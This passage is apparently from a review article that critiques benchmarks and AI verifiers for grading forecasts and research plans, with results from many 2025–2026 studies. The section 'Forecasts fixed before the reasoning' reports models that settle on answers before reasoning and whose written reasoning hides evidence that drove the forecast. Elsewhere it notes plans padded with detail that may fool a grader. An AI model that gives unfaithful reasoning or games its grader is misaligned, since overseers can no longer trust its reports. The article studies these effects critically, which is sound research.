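The plans are nearly identical. In each, the recent fall in price levels off, the bombing of the US Senate on 7 November causes a shock, and trading volume drops back from a recent peak. The verifier described the two failed plans as detailed and logical, and attributed the failures to huge new volume spikes in the forecasts that weren't in the plans. Plan 3 had suggested that volume would rise by only 30–50% on the day of the bombing, while the winning plan suggested 1.5 to 2.5 times the recent average. Much of the difference in error therefore seems to have arisen when the forecasting agent converted the plans into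 numbers, and nobody could have predicted it from the plans alone. The verifier also missed a contradiction in plan 2, which lists Veterans Day as a market holiday but includes a trading volume forecast for that day.

The grade seems to have had little effect on which samples were selected. On the solar data, the loop beat the naive method on 193 of 274 samples (70.4%), and exactly 193 samples entered the benchmark, so the requirement of a grade of 4 or better excluded none of them. The figures for pasta sales match in the same way.

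### Evidence in the verifier's favour

Three further tests support the verifier. In the first, Ahamed and colleagues took 50 reference plans and moved them to the wrong subject area or added invented events. The average grade fell from 4.22 to 1.34, and the verifier rejected 94% of the altered plans. If the verifier was given the same MASE both times, this is good evidence that its grades depend on the plans' content. If the system made a new forecast from each altered plan, the MASE probably got worse, which could account for the low grades. Ahamed and colleagues don't say whether the system made new forecasts.

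In the second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from another company, graded 100 plan summaries "blindly". Half had led to forecasts that beat the naive method, and Claude gave 98% of these a 4 or 5. It gave all the others a 1 or 2. If Claude was given only the text, this result is surprisingly strong, far better than anything in the study of human forecasters' rationales. It is also hard to reconcile with the five Apple plans, which read alike but had very different errors. However, "blindly" may mean only that Claude wasn't given the first verifier's grades.

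In the third test, three experts graded 20 samples without seeing the verifier's grades or the MASE, and their scores correlated with the verifier's at 0.70. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.87. The experts gave the reference plans 3.88 for forecasting correctness and the discarded plans 2.72. Their scores for consistency between plan and numbers were much closer, at 4.07 and 3.78. This suggests that people can tell good plans from bad ones here, unless the experts also saw the actual future values. They may have, because the judge's instructions include those values and present the task as part of the human evaluation.

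### Ten attempts against one

The headline result in *TFRBench* is that forecasts guided by the system's plans beat the naive method on 56.6% of samples, averaged over the data sets, compared with 40.2% for direct forecasts. The 56.6% equals the average share of samples for which the loop found a plan worth keeping. The agents wrote about ten plans for each sample, and the system chose among them after comparing their forecasts with the outcome. The direct forecasts had no such selection and might also have improved with ten attempts and the same selection method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of retrying.

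The same problem affects the evidence for the verifier's advice. On the solar data, the success rate was 39.1% with one loop, 70.4% with three and 88.0% with six. Ahamed and colleagues argue that lucky guesses would have made the rate oscillate or level off early. But extra loops only add chances to succeed. If each loop had an independent 39.1% chance, the share of samples that succeeded within three loops would be

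1 − (1 − 0.391)³ ≈ 0.77

and within six loops it would be about 0.95. Some samples are harder than others, so blind retries would do worse than this. Still, a rise from 39% to 88% doesn't require useful advice.

### Consistent plans with poor forecasts

Ahamed and colleagues then used the reference plans to grade other models, which saw only past data. A separate judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored four things from 1 to 5: use of domain knowledge, correct identification of trends and seasonal patterns ("forecasting correctness"), relevance of the events cited, and consistency between the reasoning and the numbers. The judge received the reference plan and the actual future values, so its grading was partly an outcome check. Its rankings agreed well with those of a second judge, Claude 4.5 (rank correlation 0.84).

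On the solar data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning scored 4.53 for consistency with its numbers but only 2.32 for forecasting correctness. Its MASE was 1.304, which is worse than the naive method and worse than the 1.114 it achieved when it gave numbers alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 3.36 for consistency and had a MASE of 0.814. The averages over all ten data sets follow a similar pattern:

| Model, with written reasoning | Consistency | Forecasting correctness | MASE |
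|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.62 | 2.76 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.39 | 2.41 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.21 | 2.03 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.85 | 2.09 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.21 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the second-best consistency score but had the largest errors. Chronos-2, a numerical forecasting model that writes no reasoning, averaged about 0.76.

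The judge's overall score did better. Ahamed and colleagues report that models with higher scores had lower errors. In their tables, the model with the highest average score also had the lowest MASE on eight of the ten data sets, though on car parts the top-scoring model had the highest MASE. Part of the relationship is built in, because the judge was given the actual values and one of its four scores is for correctness. Ahamed and colleagues also acknowledge that newer models tend to be better at both reasoning and forecasting. A correlation across models doesn't show that the better of two plans from the same model would get the higher score.

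### Narrative bias

On the Amazon data, Gemini 3 Pro's MASE was 0.715 when it gave only numbers and 1.114 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias", in which a model invents a causal story that makes its forecast worse. They associate it with unpredictable areas such as finance, and all five models made larger errors on both the Amazon and the Apple data when they wrote out their reasoning. But Gemini 3 Pro's error grew by a larger proportion on taxi trips, from 0.677 to 1.147. Written reasoning increased the error in most of the 50 combinations of model and data set, though it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's MASE from 1.037 to 0.834 on solar power and from 0.821 to 0.672 on car parts.

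The prompt for the condition without reasoning included an instruction not to think, but the models ran on their default settings, so some may still have produced hidden reasoning before answering. The comparison is probably closer to a test of writing an explanation than a test of reasoning.

*TFRBench* illustrates narrative bias with a forecast of Amazon's shares from July 2010. Gemini 3 Pro extended a seven-day cycle, treated a sudden drop to zero in the trend data as an artefact, and forecast a stable closing price of about $5.94. Amazon published its quarterly results on 22 July. The next day the price fell and trading volume surged, both of which the reference plan predicted.

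Whoever wrote the reference plan, however, could search for events in the forecast period. The plan cites strong revenue growth in the results, which outsiders couldn't have known before publication. Gemini 3 Pro had only past data, from which it might have guessed that a report was due but not how investors would react. Its trace also contains little narrative, since it names no events. The seven-day cycle is a better example of a false pattern, because shares trade five days a week. However, that cycle was already in the processed data that the model received. As for the artefact, the reference plan for road traffic treats a similar drop to zero in the same way.

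Ahamed and colleagues tested whether hindsight explains the advantage of the reference plans. When they gave the models the future events for 100 samples, the average MASE only fell from 1.78 to 1.76, and the judge's average score only rose from 3.08 to 3.11. This is reasonable evidence that the models didn't merely lack information. But it also weakens the explanation of the Amazon example, because if knowing the events hardly helps, missing one can't be the usual cause of failure. The advantage more likely comes from the system choosing the reference plans by their actual errors.

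Higher-scoring reasoning about events also did little to improve the Amazon forecasts. In a third condition, models searched for past events and predicted future ones before forecasting. Gemini 3 Pro's average judge score rose from 2.63 to 4.35, but its MASE of 0.701 was hardly better than the 0.715 it had reached with numbers alone. On data from cloud servers, where news is mostly irrelevant, predicting events made Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts much worse, raising its MASE from 0.938 to 5.469. (The text of *TFRBench* gives the starting value as 1.123, but its table lists that value for a different model.) The judge's scores partly reflected this failure, with consistency falling from 2.51 to 1.54.

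### Marked down for not knowing the news

In another published example, a model forecast Amazon's shares for seven trading days from 17 March 1998 and expected a quiet period because it saw no company news coming. The judge gave it 5 for consistency and 5 for domain knowledge, but only 2 for event relevance, because it had not mentioned Chinese economic reforms on 19 March or President Clinton's use of executive privilege on 20 March. Neither event had happened when the forecast period began.

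However, the model had cited Amazon's sales for the quarter that ended on 31 March, a figure that didn't exist yet. The judge missed the leak and described the use of quarterly results as a perfect fit for the subject. Such leaks may be rare, since Ahamed and colleagues audited the dates of events in the models' forecasts and found that about 98% complied with the time limits. But a judge that compares reasoning with an account written in hindsight can penalise a model for leaving out information that wasn't available yet, or reward it for including it.

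### Separate scores for answers and reasoning

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores reasoning separately from whether the answer was right. The benchmark has 345 questions about events whose outcomes are now known. An AI agent answers each question as of a simulated date and can search only articles published before that date. The benchmark then reports whether the answer was right, what share of the agent's sources turned out to be relevant, and how well its causal reasoning matched what happened.

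Before an event, the forecasting agent draws a graph of the developments it expects to lead to it. After the event, other agents build a graph of the developments that did. The reasoning score, called key-event recall, is the share of the five most important actual developments that appear in the forecasting agent's graph with a similar description and a date within seven days.

| Condition | Right answers (%) | Key events recovered (%) |
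|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7 | – |
| No search, with causal graph | 56.6 | 4.9 |
| Search | 68.8 | – |
| Search, with causal graph | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Search and graph, one day before the event was settled | 74.7 | 14.4 |

Searching improved the answers, but drawing a causal graph didn't. Chi and colleagues suggest that the graphs help agents identify events but not weigh conflicting evidence and turn it into a probability. GPT-4o, for example, recovered about as many key events as stronger models on the last day but gave fewer correct answers.

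The reasoning score was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Without search, forecasts with right answers included 5.1% of the key events, and those with wrong answers included 4.7%. With search, the figures were 10.8% and 8.0%, or about 0.5 and 0.4 events out of five. The relevance of the sources was more informative, with 62.6% relevant when the answer was right and 48.0% when it was wrong. Checking the sources may therefore be a better way to judge whether to trust such a forecast than checking its causal explanation.

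The low recall could have causes other than bad reasoning. Some key events may have happened after the simulated date, so no search could have found them. The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% as invented, wrongly dated or unsupported by the source. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of agreement with hindsight, not as proof of valid causal reasoning.

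Outcomes can also mislead if a model already knows them. GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of questions correctly without search, but only 52.7% after Chi and colleagues removed those that opened before its training data ended.

Live questions avoid that problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast events on prediction markets before anyone knows the result. The first evaluation covered 1,367 events. Each model receives the same news sources and market prices, then gives a probability and a short rationale. A judge scores five aspects of the reasoning, but only the probabilities count towards the forecasting results, so a persuasive rationale can't improve a model's Brier score. The rationale also may not reflect how the model made its forecast. For example, a model that copies the market price may forecast well, whatever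 reasons it gives.

### Swapping the traces

A judge may give a decent score to any trace that sounds competent, whatever forecast it accompanies. In *TimeOmni-o1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a score comes from this. Their system joins an LLM to Chronos-2. The LLM reads about an event and writes an instruction describing the timing, direction and relative size of its effect. Chronos-2 then uses the instruction to make the forecast.

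GPT-5.4 then scored each trace for agreement with a reference trace and for whether it supported the model's own output. The researchers had GPT-5.4 repeat the scoring with each trace paired with the reference or output from another sample chosen at random.

| Score from 1 to 5 | Own sample | Random other sample |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about data: agrees with reference | 4.24 | 1.89 |
| Questions about data: supports the answer | 4.72 | 1.45 |
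| Forecasts: agrees with reference | 3.18 | 2.17 |
| Forecasts: supports the forecast | 3.26 | 2.53 |

For questions about existing data, such as counting events in a series, the judge clearly distinguished real pairs from random ones. For forecasts, it gave a trace 2.53 for supporting an unrelated forecast and 3.26 for supporting its own, a difference of only 0.73. A reader who saw only the 3.26 would overestimate how closely the reasoning and the forecast were connected. Scoring random pairs as a control takes little extra work and would make the *TFRBench* scores easier to interpret.

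Even a specific score doesn't measure whether an answer is right. On the questions about data, the judge gave right answers an average of 4.90 for support and wrong answers 4.43. Zhang, Li and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that answers depend on the reasoning, because a justification invented afterwards would support wrong answers just as strongly. But an answer that faithfully followed from faulty reasoning would also have strong support, so the gap doesn't settle whether answers depend on the reasoning.

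In their other, more convincing test, they changed the size of the effect in the forecasting instruction and reran the forecast. The forecast moved in the expected direction 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it does use the instruction. Written reasoning also reduced the average forecast error by about 6% compared with a version of the system trained without it.

The reference traces for these forecasts have the same weakness as those in *TFRBench*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the future values when it wrote the traces, although it was instructed not to cite them. Agreement with these traces is therefore partly agreement with hindsight. Zhang, Li and colleagues also did not compare the GPT-5.4 judge with human raters.

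### Forecasts fixed before the reasoning

TimeOmni-o1 is designed to reason first and base its forecast on that reasoning, but an ordinary LLM's forecast may already be fixed before it writes anything. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They made the model answer immediately by inserting an empty block in place of its reasoning, then compared these answers with its usual ones.

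On 67% of the test questions, the model's immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. On two sets of less familiar questions, the immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning 64% and 56% of the time, so reasoning does change many answers.

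Sarfati and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning reflects the evidence that drives a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt of a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning didn't change beyond its normal variation. Each probability was an average of only three samples, so some of these shifts may have been chance, which the reasoning wouldn't be expected to reflect. The reasoning disclosed false evidence much more consistently. When the researchers added an invented article, the model accepted and cited it on 81% of questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A verifier that rewards citations would give the answers in the 81% a higher grade for citing the invented article.

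Other studies have found that models also make decisions early in tasks other than forecasting. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open model whose reasoning is often sound step by step but has no effect on an answer the model has already chosen. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the point at which a model settles on its answer can be detected from its internal activity in several model families.

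A reasoning score can still be useful when a model chooses its forecast before writing its plan. A bad forecast may be harder to justify than a good one, and a verifier could detect the weaker argument. The consistency score loses the most value, because the model can write a plan to match the number it has already chosen.

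## Research plans judged before and after they are carried out

The outcome of a forecast arrives by itself, but a research plan has no outcome until somebody carries it out. To test how well people judge plans, reviewers score a plan on paper, researchers carry it out, and reviewers score the result:

gap = score after execution − score before execution

A negative gap means the plan scored higher than its result. If all plans lose the same number of points, reviewers may simply be stricter about finished work. It is more informative when one kind of plan loses more points than another.

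### Forty-three ideas put to the test

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran this test on ideas for better ways to prompt language models. Human researchers wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored them all in an earlier blind study.

Forty-three researchers then carried out one idea each. The team assigned each researcher a random idea from their preferred topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table gives mean scores out of 10.

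| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on all four measures. Effectiveness is the measure closest to a forecast, because reviewers first guessed whether a method would work and later saw the results. On this measure, AI ideas lost 1.88 points and human ideas lost 0.05.

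The study more strongly supports the conclusion that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones before execution than the conclusion that the human ideas were better. The human ideas scored higher after execution, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point. Most become significant when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

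Within each group, the first overall score had little correlation with the second (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas). Because there were so few ideas, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas, so the first score could still be moderately useful for predicting the second.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One called an idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, almost all reviewers considered the actual performance. They also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before. Nobody could have known the results from the plan, but a careful reader might have noticed that a method needed a lot of computing or that a comparison was weak.

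### From expert reviewers to AI verifiers

All these graders were human experts. An AI verifier that reads the same plan also lacks the results, so it shares that part of the problem. But the size of the gap doesn't generalize to AI verifiers, because it depends on how these particular reviewers responded to one model's proposals.

AI judges can't simply replace experts. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares three AI models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. No model's ratings correlated with the experts' above 0.35 on any measure, and the AI ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may agree with experts more closely, but even close agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right.

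Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested an AI judge on 26 early versions of research ideas. For each one, they paired the version that the authors went on to carry out with a quick, untested rewrite by a language model, and gave the judge only the text. The judge preferred the authors' version overall in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10. In the other three, its choice changed when the order of the two versions changed. It preferred the authors' version on novelty by 19 to 3, but the rewrite on effectiveness by 13 to 10. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 641 words against 504.

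Some of those preferences for the rewrite may have been correct, since nobody knows how the rewrites would have turned out. It is more worrying that the authors' lead over the rewrites shrank to 13 against 9 when Li and Chen let a judge search the literature before assessing novelty. The judge counted it against the authors that their specific claims matched related papers, but it did not challenge some of the rewrites' claims because they were too general to match anything.

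Researchers can also check ideas against later publications, which takes less work than running experiments. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored 200 AI-written ideas by whether they resembled papers from the following 30 months, and by those papers' citations and venues. Ideas from a system that searched the literature averaged 0.297 on this measure, against 0.119 for ideas from the same model without search. An AI judge gave the two groups almost identical overall scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the search system, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on the publication-based measure, with a rank correlation of −0.29.

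Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But an idea can score on this measure only if it resembles what other people later published, so truly original ideas would also tend to score badly. The model that generated the ideas was also trained on data from the first six months of the period it was supposed to predict.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

A rating of a plan's quality combines several criteria, such as originality and clarity, and no experiment can prove it wrong. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) sets a narrower task. A model reads two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and predicts which will do better on a given set of benchmarks. Experimental results then show whether the prediction was correct.

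Wen and colleagues took the pairs of ideas and their results from conference papers, then removed the results from the descriptions. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The system could search older papers.

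Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of test pairs. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the ideas in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. They describe the result as no better than guessing, but a model that guessed at random each time would get only 25%, so the 52% may reflect some knowledge.

Training on past outcomes raised accuracy to 77%. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only traces that had led to correct predictions, but that version scored 48%. They suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound even when the prediction was right.

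The comparison with human experts used 45 difficult pairs about language models. A majority vote among five experts was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29, a promising but small difference. The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, apparently for the same project as the 43 ideas above. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each of these pairs compared a new idea with its baseline, so if most of the new ideas failed, always picking the baseline could also have scored well.

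Training on outcomes doesn't remove every surface preference. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features that might sway the system, such as complexity or a narrow focus, and kept 289 of them. The system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature, and still right on 68.5% where it didn't. Some of this gap may be justified, because complex methods sometimes work better.

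Later work has extended the approach. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on such comparisons can match or beat frontier models. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions. Its models picked the better solution 61.5% of the time when also given a verified analysis of the data.

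### Larger tests in 2026

AI agents can now write and run experiments, which makes research plans much easier to carry out. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out hundreds of AI-written ideas for training language models. Two Claude models completed over 90% of their own ideas on one of the study's two research problems. The study measures how well the ideas worked but does not compare the results with earlier ratings. Two larger tests from October 2026 do record predictions of the results in advance, but not grades for the plans.

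In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight machine-learning tasks. Half the prompts asked for a change that would improve the score, and half for one that would worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the idea and the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that predictions and results shared about half their variance. The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% and had an R² of 0.13. Accuracy also varied by task, with Opus 5.5 reaching an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

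An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, far above the correlations for the human reviewers' overall scores, but the tasks are very different. The models knew the starting score, could read the code, and had to predict only one number on a familiar kind of problem. The mixture of helpful and harmful changes probably also made the predictions easier, because ordinary research ideas all aim to help and may differ less in their effects.

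Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They fitted a line that gives the predicted change for each actual change, and its slope was below 1 for every model (0.61 for Opus 5.5). But a well-calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because large changes are partly surprises. A researcher choosing an experiment needs the reverse line, which gives the average actual change for each prediction. Its slope is R² divided by the first slope:

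0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 point, the actual change was about 0.8 points on average. For the other four models, the average was between 0.62 and 0.72 points. Someone relying on any of the five models' predictions would therefore have overestimated the effects of its ideas on average.

Past results can improve such predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of 2,653 experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. They had Claude Opus 5 predict the gain from each new experiment, with and without the results of earlier experiments in the same setting. Across five settings, the mean rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with them.

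Extra reasoning helped much less than records of past results. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. The records had to be relevant, however. A simple statistical method that used records from other settings predicted that one change to a training algorithm would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The new setting already used a version of that algorithm, and the change made the results worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

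### Plans trained on rubrics but never carried out

Running experiments is still slow or impossible in many fields, including much of medicine. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to write research plans without carrying any of them out. Another model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten rubric items from each. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. It counted an item as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient.

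Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan.

| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
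| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that experts, and not only the grader, prefer the plans produced by the training. Average usefulness rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The evaluation can't establish that the plans would lead to better research, because the 73.4% reflects opinions about results that nobody obtained. Those opinions closely resemble the judgements of expected effectiveness that did not hold up for AI ideas in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang.

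The low feasibility score is a particular reason for caution. In that earlier study, AI ideas often proposed evaluations by native speakers or experts, which impressed reviewers but proved too expensive to carry out. When Goel and colleagues asked experts about results, they told them to imagine a plan "implemented to the word", so the answers don't account for this problem. Their model's plans also became more complicated with training, and late in training they included superfluous details that may have fooled the grader. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for the expert comparison.

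The rubrics contain some indirect information about outcomes, because they come from papers that reviewers had accepted. Experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. But a published paper shows one approach that worked well enough to publish, and seldom shows which other plans would have failed. A rubric drawn from it may reward plans for resembling that approach.

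### When execution changes the result

The results of a plan also depend on the people or agents who carry it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang counted about three changes per idea during execution, with similar numbers for AI and human ideas. Six AI ideas had a planned human evaluation dropped, but even without those six, scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas. Reviewers also rated both groups as equally faithful to the original plans. Changes during execution therefore explain little of the difference in how far scores fell.

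Automated research may alter ideas more. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes ideas that drifted towards the familiar topic of interpretability as AI agents repeatedly refined them. Any result, good or poor, then reflects the revised idea.

The choice of agent can also decide whether an idea gets a result at all. On one problem in Si, Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 84% of its own ideas, but GPT-5 completed only 42% of Claude's ideas. Counting the unfinished ideas as bad would have mistaken failures of implementation for flaws in the plans. The agent mattered much less when Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread, probably because most of the ideas specified exactly what to change.

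Reviewers of a finished paper judge the writing and the choice of experiments as well as the finding. In the study of 43 ideas, people working on human ideas spent 113 hours on average and those working on AI ideas spent 94. This difference could have affected the papers. Random assignment makes a systematic difference in skill unlikely, but with 19 projects in one group and 24 in the other, one group could still have had better researchers by chance.

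A benchmark score isn't influenced by the write-up, but it covers less. An experiment that fails for an interesting reason gets no credit, and a gain on a small model may disappear on a larger one. Si, Hashimoto and Yang's ideas all concerned prompting, and most of the larger tests concern machine learning, where a computer can run the experiment and measure the result. These studies largely don't test whether ratings of a plan for a clinical trial or a new business hold up any better.

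## Selection experiments: choosing the answer with the highest score

A laboratory that can test only one in ten of its research plans has to choose which to test before it sees any results. An AI system has to make a similar choice when a policy writes several answers to a question and the user wants one. A verifier can make that choice without any change to the policy, and researchers can test how well it chooses by using questions with known answers.

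### Ways to select

Suppose a policy answers a multiple-choice question eight times and a verifier scores each attempt, with these invented results:

| Answer | Times given | Score each time | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A majority vote picks A, best-of-N selection picks C for having the highest single score, and a weighted vote picks B for having the highest total score. Voting requires answers that match exactly, so it suits exam questions better than plans. If the verifier only passes or fails answers, the system can also resample, drawing new answers until one passes.

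Step-by-step search uses the scores before any answer is complete. In the version Song and colleagues describe, the policy proposes several next steps for each unfinished trace, a PRM scores the extended traces, and the system keeps the few with the highest scores. It repeats this until the traces reach an answer. Search does less work on hopeless traces, but it relies on many more scores and can't recover a good trace that it discards early.

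Selection can only find a right answer if the policy has written one, so its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, where coverage reaches 98% with enough samples but the accuracy of a majority vote stays near 43%. A good verifier could recover much of that gap.

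### What a pass is worth

If a policy is right 20% of the time and a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers, 18 of the 20 right ones and 16 of the 80 wrong ones pass. A passed answer is therefore right about 53% of the time (18 out of 34).

If the policy is right only 5% of the time, the same verifier passes 4.5 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100, and a passed answer is right about 19% of the time. The verifier is no worse than before, but it has far more wrong answers to let through. In general, if p is the chance that the policy is right, t the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass, then

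chance that a passed answer is right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make a passed answer likelier to be right. If the system draws N answers and picks at random among those that pass, Iyengar shows that its chance of success is

success = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

For the two policies in the example, this gives:

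| Attempts | Coverage, policy right 20% | Success | Coverage, policy right 5% | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 89% | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| 100 | 100% | 53% | 99% | 19% |

With 100 attempts, the weaker policy almost always produces at least one right answer, but the system still submits a wrong one about four times in five. The best way to raise the ceiling is for the verifier to pass fewer wrong answers. For the policy that is right 20% of the time, cutting f from 20% to 2% raises the ceiling from 53% to 92%, while passing every right answer raises it only to 56%.

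### Why retrying stops paying

The formula treats all questions as equally hard. When difficulty varies, an answer that passes only after many failures is less likely to be right than one that passes early, because the questions still unanswered by then are mostly hard ones. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time on half the questions and 5% on the other half. An answer that passes on the first attempt is right 39% of the time, but one that first passes on the eleventh attempt is right 28% of the time.

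Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. Their verifier was a short set of tests for each program, and a much longer set decided whether the program was correct. Such tests are an incomplete check of outcomes, not a reasoning verifier, but wrong answers that pass do the same harm in both cases. They gave a system 1 point for a correct program and deducted points for a faulty one that passed the short set. With a deduction of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even though they deducted nothing for the attempts themselves. With a large enough deduction, the best choice was to make no attempts.

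*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) extends the finding to mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier, and the paper reports that more of them were wrong when the policy had needed more attempts. LLM judges underestimated how many were wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that some weak models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried, because too many of their programs that passed the tests were faulty. Iyengar reports that the stronger model's errors were harder to catch, with 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passing the tests but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Both findings can be true because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and all correct programs pass, these rates would make about 12% of the weak model's passing programs faulty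 and 3% of the strong model's.

### Whose errors a verifier catches

Reasoning verifiers have the same trouble with strong models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem, then judged samples of all the models' answers, half right and half wrong where possible. The judging model had no reference answer, and it wrote out its reasoning before ending with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

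Verifiers accepted more right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no clear effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. Zhou and colleagues suggest, based on individual cases, that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. A verifier is more likely to get a hard problem wrong, and it would then reject a right answer that differs from its own.

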